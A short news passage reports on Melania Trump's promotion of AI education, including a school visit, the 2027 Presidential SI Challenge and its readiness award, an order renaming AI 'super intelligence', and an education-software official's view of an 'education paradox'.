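On 15 September, a week before the New York lunch, Melania Trump visited Mountain View Elementary School in Jefferson, North Carolina. She talked with pupils, teachers and staff about how they used technology and AI in class, and said the United States must lead in AI, according to PBS News' *First lady Melania Trump says kids need to learn AI 'to lead'* (2026).

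The student initiative she promoted on television in November was the next round of the same competition, which the White House had announced in October as the 2027 Presidential SI Challenge. "SI" stands for "super intelligence". On 29 September President Trump had ordered federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", Giella reported. AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than people, but the order kept the existing legal definition of AI, so pupils can enter the challenge using an ordinary chatbot.

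Teams of students use AI to tackle a problem in their school or community. Schools can also earn a new award, the First Lady Seal of SI Readiness, by completing a series of steps. They have until 18 December to sign up and until 30 April 2027 to finish. When describing the competition, the first lady repeated her advice to be "vigilant" and not believe everything AI systems produce.

Tracy Weeks, a policy director at Instructure, supported the aim of making students and teachers more comfortable with AI. Instructure makes the Canvas software that many schools use, and it could benefit if schools use more technology. But Weeks also described an "education paradox" in which schools have to prepare children for a future with AI while limiting screen time and keeping them safe.
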